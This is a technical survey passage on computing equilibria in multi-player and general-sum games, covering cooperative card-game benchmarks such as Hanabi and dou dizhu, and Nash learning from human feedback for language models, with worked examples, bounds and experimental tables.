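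With a third player, equilibrium play is no longer safe, even when the payoffs add up to zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. If all three choose by tossing a fair coin, their policies form an equilibrium worth 0 to each player. But if two of them switch to always choosing heads, the third, still tossing a coin, loses 1 per game on average. An equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone, so zero exploitability no longer limits what a player can lose.

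### What PPAD-hardness means

Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but gives no quick way to find one. Finding one in a general-sum game is PPAD-hard, even with two players who each move once. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard PPAD problem, End of the Line.

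Suppose $2^n$ points are joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Point 0 has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find any other point with exactly one arrow. Such a point must exist, because the path from point 0 can't loop back on itself without giving some point one arrow in too many, so it must end somewhere. Two short programs give the next and previous points for any point, but there is no complete list of the arrows. With $n = 100$, following the path from point 0 could take $10^{30}$ steps.

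A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for End of the Line and every other problem in PPAD. "Fast" means that the computing time grows polynomially with input size. Computer scientists know of no such algorithm and generally doubt that one exists.

Deng and colleagues proved that general-sum Markov games, in which play moves between states that everyone can see, are in the same class. Adding states and repeated moves therefore does not make the problem fundamentally harder than a single simultaneous choice. But value iteration, which solves the zero-sum version, cannot find stationary equilibria here, meaning equilibria in which players use the same action probabilities every time play returns to a state. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) mentions a small game in which each of two players controls one state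 with two actions, and the only stationary equilibrium is mixed. As in Kuhn poker, the values of the actions alone do not determine how often to play each one.

A neural network cannot remove this difficulty. Training is an algorithm, so a training method that quickly found an equilibrium in every game would solve every PPAD problem quickly. But the hardness proofs show only that some games are hard, and they construct those games by encoding logic circuits as payoffs. Games met in practice may be much easier. For example, the equilibrium predictors of Duan and colleagues had very small errors on new games from the same families as the training games.

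### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Many researchers settle for an equilibrium that is easier to compute. A coarse correlated equilibrium again uses a coordinator, who draws a joint action $a$ from a known distribution $\sigma$ and tells each player their own part. Each player has to decide whether to follow the coordinator before hearing the recommendation, and following must be at least as good as any fixed action:

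$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\left[u_i(a)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\left[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\right] - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and action } a_i'.$$

An ordinary correlated equilibrium is stricter because players must also be willing to follow their recommendations after hearing them. Suppose a coordinator in rock-paper-scissors picks one of the six pairs of different moves at random and tells each player only their own move. A player who commits in advance to a fixed move earns 0 on average, the same as by following the recommendations, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who hears "rock" knows the opponent will play paper or scissors, and would gain 1/2 on average by switching to scissors.

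Regret minimisation leads to coarse correlated equilibria in any game. If every player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, a coordinator can draw a past round at random and have everyone use their policy from that round, which gives an $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium.

The players have to use policies from the same round, but CFR's average policies are equivalent to each player drawing a round separately. Separate draws are harmless in two-player zero-sum games but can fail in other games. For example, if two drivers both kept left in half the rounds and right in the rest, they would crash half the time when following their separate average policies. Networks that each output one player's probabilities therefore need a shared random signal to play a correlated equilibrium.

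For a game with a single move, linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that this advantage disappears for stationary policies in Markov games. Approximating such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players who take turns. (The result is unconditional if nobody may gain by deviating from any state. If the condition applies only to the start of the game, the proof relies on a further conjecture about PPAD.)

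Turn-based games show why correlation does not help. Only one player acts in each state, so the coordinator has nothing to correlate, and a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Hansen and Nie showed that with payoffs between 0 and 1, finding one to within $\varepsilon$ is PPAD-hard for any $\varepsilon$ below about 0.0006. Their theorem leaves open whether finding one to within 0.01, which would be accurate enough for many purposes, is also hard. They also constructed three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium contains irrational probabilities, which a table of fractions cannot store exactly.

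Policies that may also depend on the step number are much easier to compute. In a game with a known number of steps, each state at the last step is a game with a single move, and the program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium for it. The payoffs from these equilibria give the values needed to solve the step before, and the program works back to the start in this way. A stationary policy has no last step to begin from, because the value of each state depends on the same policy the program is trying to find.

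The method also works for endless games with discounting, because late payoffs add little to the total. With a discount factor of 0.99, ignoring everything after step 461 changes the total payoff by at most 1 percent of its maximum possible size. The policy then needs a table for each of the 461 steps instead of a single table, whereas a network could take the step number as an extra input.

This backward calculation requires knowing the rules of the game, but players who have to discover the payoffs and transitions through play can still learn an equilibrium of this kind. Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first algorithm that does this without needing a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of players. Earlier methods either needed exponentially many samples or produced policies that depended on the whole history. Each player can run the new algorithm separately, provided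 that they share random numbers.

### Avoiding the growth in joint actions

Ten players with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, joint actions. A table that gives one player's payoff for each joint action needs that many entries in every state. With twenty players, it needs 95 trillion.

A player can avoid this by learning only the values of their own actions, averaged over what the others do:

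$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\left[r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}) + V_i(s')\right],$$

where $r_i$ is the immediate payoff, $s'$ the next state and $V_i$ its value to the player. This takes five entries per state, however many other players there are. The player can estimate them by playing and averaging the results, because the others supply their own actions and nobody has to list the combinations. The drawback is that the averages go out of date whenever another player changes policy.

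Cui, Zhang and Du (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space*, deal with this by storing old policies instead of old data. Their program repeatedly uses the stored policies to play new games, so its estimates reflect the other players' current behaviour. It controls all the players during training, so it can also keep the other players' policies fixed while it takes many samples.

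To handle large numbers of states, they replace the table with a linear function. Each player $i$ has a known list of $d$ features $\phi_i(s, a_i)$ for every state and action, and the values must satisfy

$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \phi_i(s, a_i)^\top \theta_i.$$

The weights $\theta_i$ may change when the other players change their policies, but the features must stay fixed. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Cui and Du, 2024) states the full assumption, which is that the player's expected immediate loss and the probabilities of the next state must both be linear in the features for every combination of the others' policies that the algorithm might use.

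The next table compares how many samples four algorithms need to find an $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium with $m$ players and $H$ steps, leaving out constants and most logarithms. $S$ is the number of states and $A$ is the largest number of actions any player has. Yuanhao Wang and colleagues developed their algorithm independently in 2023. *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes a simulator that can return to any state already visited, while the other three algorithms only play games from the start. The last column is for ten players with five actions each, ten steps, ten features, a billion states and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is 1 percent of the payoff range.

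| Algorithm | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | $m^4 H^{10} d^4 / \varepsilon^4$ | $10^{22}$ |
| Yuanhao Wang and colleagues | $m^2 H^6 d^4 A^5 / \varepsilon^2$ | $3 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Dai and colleagues | $m^4 H^6 d^5 \ln S / \varepsilon^2$ | $2 \times 10^{18}$ |
| Fan and colleagues | $m^2 H^6 d^3 \min(\ln S / d,\, A) / \varepsilon^2$ | $2 \times 10^{13}$ |

Nobody could collect this much data for such a small problem, so only the growth rates are informative. Going from ten players to twenty multiplies the bound of Cui and colleagues by 16, but the number of joint actions by 9.8 million. With five actions, the bound of Dai and colleagues is higher than the one above it, but with 100 actions it would be about 500,000 times lower.

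Cui and colleagues can also reach an ordinary correlated equilibrium with $A$ times as many samples. They reach a Nash equilibrium only in potential games, such as choosing routes through traffic. In these games, a single function of everyone's policies rises whenever one player improves their own payoff by changing policy. Players who take turns improving their policies keep raising this function, so they never return to an earlier combination of policies.

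Deep networks are far from meeting these assumptions. A deep network's last layer is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute, but those features keep changing during training, and no theorem guarantees that the true values are linear in them. The designer can always satisfy the assumption by giving every state-action pair its own feature, but with a billion states and five actions, $d$ is then 5 billion, and $d^4$ alone is about $6 \times 10^{38}$. Fan and colleagues allow slightly nonlinear values, but their features are still fixed in advance.

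The theorems also assume that every player sees the full state, which excludes card games with hidden hands. They do help explain why independent PPO often works well in practice, which Cui and colleagues call surprising. In independent PPO, each player learns separately and treats the others as part of the environment, even though this means the environment keeps changing.

### Results in Hanabi and dou dizhu

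Sokota and colleagues applied the design of Ataraxos, which combines self-play training with search during play, to two games that are not two-player zero-sum. In Hanabi, two to five players cooperate to build five coloured stacks of cards in ascending order. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and players can give each other only limited hints. The highest possible score is 25. The next table gives average scores over 10,000 games, first for the networks alone and then with every player searching.

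| Players | Score, no search | Score, search | Perfect games, no search | Perfect games, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 27% | 58% |

These were the best results so far for every number of players. Each policy network trained for two days on a single GPU, and the two-player result used about a hundredth of the computing power of the previous record. The average score rose with each additional player who searched. In the five-player game, the first player to search raised the share of perfect games from 27 to 39 percent, while the fifth added only about one percentage point.

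In dou dizhu, a landlord with a larger hand plays against two peasants, who win or lose together but cannot see each other's cards. Ataraxos beat PerfectDou by 0.199 ± 0.015 points a game and the earlier DouZero by 0.350 ± 0.016, averaged over both roles. Without search, it beat PerfectDou by 0.152, the same margin as Fan and Farina's method, so most of its advantage came from training.

Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful for coordinating the peasants. Against the network without search, adding search gained the peasants 0.12 points and the landlord 0.095. The scores have standard errors of about 0.035, so the difference between these gains could easily be chance. The difference was larger against DouZero, where search gained the peasants 0.126 points and the landlord almost nothing.

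Neither experiment measured how close the policies were to an equilibrium. In both games, Ataraxos's teammates were copies of itself, so the results do not show how well it would cooperate with other teammates.

### Copies and strangers

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two players choose one of three actions at the same time and both receive the payoff shown:

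$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Self-play finds "both first" or "both second", each worth 2. Policies from different runs may have learned different actions and get −2 when paired, so pairs from different runs get 0 on average. If all the policies had learned the third action, they would get 1 with any partner.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in calling a self-sustaining arbitrary choice of this kind a convention. In Hanabi, for example, players can use a hint about a card's colour to mean "play this card" or "keep this card", and copies of the same player always agree on the meaning.

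To measure the problem, researchers train the same program several times with different random seeds and pair the resulting policies, which they call cross-play. Forkel and colleagues did this in Hanabi with PPO and two sizes of entropy bonus:

| Entropy weight | Two players, copies | Two players, strangers | Four players, copies | Four players, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
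| 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

With the small entropy bonus, four policies from separate training runs scored almost nothing together, although each was nearly perfect when playing with copies of itself. The larger bonus almost eliminated this difference. An entropy bonus damps cycling in zero-sum games. Here it also selects an equilibrium, because it discourages a policy from committing to one of several equivalent conventions. Forkel and colleagues proved that when the bonus's weight exceeds some finite value, every training run ends at the same policy, which treats equivalent actions alike. The proof covers only policies stored in tables and trained with infinitely small steps.

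A large bonus also makes play more random, so after training they keep only the most likely action in each situation. This does not always fix the policy. In one example, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal, give up points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The light is useless between strangers because nothing determines whether "on" means cat or dog.

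If the penalty for showing the animal is 3, the high-entropy method learns to show it and scores 7. If the penalty is 8, showing the animal would still score 2, but the method learns to end the game instead, because Bob guesses too randomly during training for Alice to make up the penalty.

Other-Play, an older method, trains each policy with partners whose equivalent actions have been randomly relabelled, so arbitrary conventions stop working. The designer has to know which actions are equivalent. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether changing only the random seed is a fair test of this method. They used 22 variations of the code to train policies for Yokai, a cooperative card game, and kept the 11 variations whose policies scored well enough with their own copies. Policies that had not trained together scored 4.89 on average when they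 came from the same variation and 4.85 when they came from different ones. Cross-play between seeds therefore seems a reasonable test, at least in this game, of whether policies built by separate teams that agreed on a method can cooperate. It does not test cooperation with people or with policies trained by other methods.

Separately trained policies do not always learn different conventions. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving policies from five separate runs did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. This may be partly because real streets already determine which side to drive on.

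Shared background knowledge may have a similar effect. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked language models to write game-playing programs that would cooperate with independently written ones. The models could test each program only with copies of itself. In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, Other-Play scored 6.6 with copies and 4.8 with independently produced partners, while programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 and 7.3.

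Programs written by different language models also cooperated well, perhaps because the models had learned to treat similar solutions as obvious. In Overcooked V2, a cooking game, some programs still scored lower with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. In one layout that requires players to form a convention during play, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 with copies and 120 with unfamiliar partners, while standard self-play scored 194 and −30.

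## Language models as equilibrium policies

A language model is also a policy network, and researchers have trained some to play a two-player zero-sum game. In Nash learning from human feedback, two copies of a model each answer the same prompt, and the copy whose answer people prefer wins. Munos, Valko and colleagues named the method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the idea to earlier work by Wang, Liu and Jin.

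The state is the prompt $x$, and an action is a whole answer $y$. The payoff $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to the other player's answer $y'$. The two players' payoffs add up to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum. Both players have the same options, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival.

Each player sees the whole prompt and acts only once, which makes the game simpler than poker in every respect except its size. A table would need a row for every prompt and a column for every possible text. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the vocabulary of the model Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which allows over $10^{510}$ texts of 100 tokens. A language model avoids the columns by choosing one token at a time:

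$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_j \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}).$$

It can still mix whole answers in set proportions, by randomising at the tokens where they differ.

### Answers that beat one another in a circle

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives each answer a single score $r(y)$ and trains the model to write high-scoring answers. The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

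$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80 percent of the time. Munos and colleagues proved that the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate over the comparisons in the data. If each pair appears equally often in the data, every answer wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score. By these scores, always giving A is as good as any other policy, but it loses 80 percent of the time to a policy that always gives C.

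As in rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time, and no rival does better than even against it.

The scores also depend on which comparisons people made. If nobody compared A with C, scores of 2.77, 1.39 and 0 would fit the data perfectly. Under those scores, A should beat C 94 percent of the time, but it actually loses 80 percent of the time.

A group can have circular preferences even if each member ranks the answers consistently. If one person ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. But consistent rankings cannot produce a circle in which all three win rates are 80 percent, because each person can hold at most two of the three preferences, so the win rates cannot average more than two thirds.

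### The penalty for leaving the reference model

In practice, training penalises the model for moving away from a reference model $\rho$, usually the model at the start of this training. One reason is that the preference estimates are most reliable for the kind of answers the reference writes. The first player's payoff becomes

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \alpha D(\pi, \rho) + \alpha D(\pi', \rho),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty. The reference model acts as a fixed magnet.

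The unregularised game can have many equilibria, but this one has exactly one. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, give the condition it must satisfy, which in terms of probabilities is

$$\pi(y) \propto \rho(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\alpha}.$$

Suppose two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both satisfied it. Taking logarithms, subtracting one equation from the other and averaging with weights $\pi_1 - \pi_2$ gives

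$$D(\pi_1, \pi_2) + D(\pi_2, \pi_1) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{y, y'} \big(\pi_1(y) - \pi_2(y)\big)\, P(y \succ y')\, \big(\pi_1(y') - \pi_2(y')\big).$$

The right side is zero, because $P(y \succ y')$ and $P(y' \succ y)$ add up to 1 and the weights add up to 0. Both divergences are therefore zero and the policies are the same.

The penalty moves the equilibrium, as it does in other games. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 80, 10 and 10 percent. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the equilibrium probabilities are about 47, 12 and 41 percent, and always giving C wins 61 percent of the time against them. With $\alpha = 0.008$, C wins only 50.6 percent. (RLHF with equal scores and the same kind of penalty would leave the reference model unchanged, and C beats that 71 percent of the time.)

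In general, a rival $\pi'$ can win against the regularised equilibrium $\pi^*$ with probability at most

$$\frac{1}{2} + \alpha \big( D(\pi', \rho) - D(\pi^*, \rho) \big).$$

This bound is useful with three answers but seldom with whole texts. If a rival always gives the same 100-token answer, and the reference gives each token of that answer a probability of 1/4, the rival's divergence from the reference is about 139. Even with $\alpha = 0.008$, the bound then does not rule out the rival winning every time, unless the equilibrium is also very far from the reference.

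### One round of Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent. For a game small enough for a table, each round has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference to get an opponent, $\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1 - \eta\alpha} \rho(y)^{\eta\alpha}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
2. Calculate how often each answer beats this opponent.
3. Make the winning answers more likely, starting from the opponent's probabilities: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$.

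In the example with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 5$, the model starts as the reference, and its first opponent is also the reference. Against this opponent, A wins 50 percent of the time, B 29 percent and C 71 percent. After the first round, the model's probabilities for A, B and C are 71, 3 and 25 percent. In the second round, mixing moves the opponent back towards the reference, to 78, 6 and 16 percent, and the model learns to beat that opponent.

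With a step size that shrinks over time, the last policy approaches the regularised equilibrium:

$$D(\pi^*, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\alpha^2 (T + 1)}.$$

The method therefore does not need an average policy, which could require storing many full copies of the language model. However, the bound is loose when the penalty is weak. With $\alpha = 0.008$, the value used in the experiments, it is 12.5 after 10,000 rounds. The bound must fall to 0.02 to guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.1 from equilibrium, which takes about 6 million rounds.

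### From the theorem to a language model

The version for language models keeps the idea but not the exact steps. The program picks a prompt and samples one answer $y$ from the current model and one answer $y'$ from the mixed opponent. A separate network, the preference model, estimates the probability that people would prefer $y$. The program then takes one gradient step in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \left( P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \frac{1}{2} - \alpha \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} \right).$$

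An answer thus becomes more likely if it wins by more than its penalty.

Besides using shared parameters, which proofs for tables do not cover, this departs from the theorem in several ways. A single gradient step replaces the exact update in step 3. The opponent mixes the two models' scores for each token, which gives a different distribution from mixing their probabilities for whole texts. The reference's share of the mixture, $\beta$, is a separate setting instead of the product $\eta\alpha$. The model plays against itself when $\beta = 0$ and learns to beat the fixed reference when $\beta = 1$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes $\beta$ as a trade-off between robustness to new opponents and staying close to the data.

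Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They fitted the 3-billion-parameter preference model to 92,820 human comparisons, and its predictions matched human choices on up to 78 percent of test pairs. They then used a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, to judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match. The next table shows each model's win rate in percent, with a margin of error of up to 2.3 points.

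| Model | Against the reference | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| Self-play ($\beta = 0$) | 98.3 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.125$ | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.25$ | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Nash-MD, $\beta = 0.375$ | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| Trained to beat the reference ($\beta = 1$) | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |

The top five models have nearly the same win rate against the reference. RLHF has the highest, although it loses to all three Nash-MD models. The model trained only to beat the reference has the lowest, and Munos and colleagues suggest it may have overfit to the preference model. The results for Nash-MD do not change smoothly with $\beta$, so some of the lead at $\beta = 0.125$ may be luck. Munos and colleagues also say they did not design the experiment to rank Nash learning against RLHF.

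### Convergence without the penalty

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, studied optimistic multiplicative weights, an algorithm that needs no penalty and so avoids the bias a penalty introduces. Each round, it first makes a provisional policy using the win rates against the previous provisional policy. It then returns to the actual policy and updates it using the win rates against the new provisional one. This anticipates the opponent's next move, which damps the cycling.

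They proved that, after an initial period, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round, which is called linear convergence. The theorem requires a full-support equilibrium, which gives every answer a positive probability. The circle of three answers has one. Adding a fourth answer that loses to the other three removes it, because every equilibrium then gives the fourth answer zero probability. When the actions are whole texts, a single string of gibberish that people reliably reject has the same effect, so the theorem does not apply to a realistic language model.

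The bound on the initial period is also very large because it contains the factor $|A|^2/\varepsilon^6$, where $|A|$ is the number of answers and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium being approached. With 100 answers, $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/100, so the factor is at least $10^{16}$. Chen and colleagues believe their bounds can be tightened.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on random preference matrices. They did not have the computing resources to test it on a language model. With 10 answers and a table, the method converged linearly on every matrix. With 100 answers and a neural network, it still did better than the five other algorithms tested, but its progress was noisier. The regularised methods levelled off at a distance from the equilibrium that was set by their penalty.

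### Answers the model never tries

These convergence proofs assume that the algorithm has access to the win rate for every pair of answers. In training, it gets this information only for the answers it samples. If the reference model almost never generates a particular excellent answer, self-play may never sample that answer and so never detect that it wins.

In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed INPO, a standard method that repeatedly samples answers from the current model and updates it on the comparisons. They constructed a game and proved that the number of samples INPO needs in it grows exponentially with $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.0025$, the weight in their main experiments, INPO fails in this game with at least 95 percent probability if it has fewer than $10^{41}$ samples.

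Their remedy adds an explorer, a second policy chosen to give answers on which the current model could still be badly wrong given the comparisons so far. Another term keeps each new model close to the previous one's answers. The number of samples needed then no longer grows exponentially with $1/\alpha$. The proof assumes a finite set of policies and an exact search for the explorer, so for language models they used an approximation called DENPO, which needs less compute.

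Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for three rounds with 20,000 prompts per round. Its win rates against fixed answers were measured on two chat benchmarks and averaged over three training runs. On Arena-Hard, the fixed answers come from GPT-4. XPO is an exploration method based on a single score.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o mini | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o mini |
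|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1% | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step | 53.7% | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO, step 8 times larger | 30.2% | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, default step | 52.0% | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO, step 8 times larger | 58.3% | 47.9% | 55.1% |

INPO improved the model considerably at its default setting, so real prompts are not like the worst case. DENPO was no better at that setting and had an advantage only with larger steps and a weaker penalty. The experiment also provides little evidence about circular preferences, because the training feedback came from a model that gives each answer a single score, and preferences based on such scores cannot be circular.

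### A small table for each prompt

A program can also look for an equilibrium while it answers, using a small table. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) sample 64 answers to a prompt and have a preference model compare all 2,016 pairs. They then use linear programming to find the equilibrium of the 64×64 game and draw the final answer from that equilibrium. A variant uses mirror descent instead of linear programming. Neither version changes the language model.

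They tested this on 100 prompts from HelpSteer2, a set of general requests, using the small model Qwen3-0.6B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged its answers against the dataset's own, with a draw counting as half a win. The unmodified model scored 34.2 percent, and Nash-MD training raised this to 41.5 percent. Choosing among 64 answers scored 50.5 percent with linear programming and 52.0 percent with mirror descent. The comparison favours search because it used far more computation per answer and the Nash-MD training made only one pass through the data.

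Picking the answer with the highest average win rate did almost as well as solving the game. With a larger base model, it scored 67.9 percent on HelpSteer2, compared with 68.8 percent for the equilibrium. In 73.8 percent of the samples, that answer beat each of the other 63, so the equilibrium policy always chose it. Circular preferences therefore seem to matter for at most a minority of prompts, according to this preference model.

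### Win rates and exploitability

For a single prompt, a policy's exploitability in the preference game is

$$\max_y P(y \succ \pi \mid x) - \frac{1}{2}.$$

It is 0.3 for the policy that always gives A in the circle. None of these papers measures it for a trained language model. Chen and colleagues calculated the duality gap, which is twice this quantity, but only for their random matrices. Nan and colleagues and Hosseini and colleagues proved bounds on the gap, then reported win rates against chosen baselines. Hosseini and colleagues' bound is proportional to a quantity at least as large as the number of possible answers, so it guarantees nothing for whole texts.

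Munos and colleagues compared every pair of 14 models, which is the closest thing to a measurement of exploitability. The self-play model lost 59.2 percent of its matches against the best Nash-MD model, so its exploitability is at least 0.092 with PaLM 2 as the judge. No other model won more than 47 percent of its matches against that Nash-MD model, but none had been trained to beat it.

Training an attacker against a finished model would be a stronger test. The $\beta = 1$ run already trains one against the reference model, and the same method could be used here. An attacker might succeed only by exploiting errors in the preference model, so people or an independent judge would have to confirm that its answers are better.

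Even an exact win rate would be an average over people. Horwitz and colleagues point out that an answer some people love and others hate can have the same average win rate as one that nearly everyone finds acceptable. They propose that each player instead optimise a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In their experiments, this raised win rates on safety without a statistically significant loss in overall preference.
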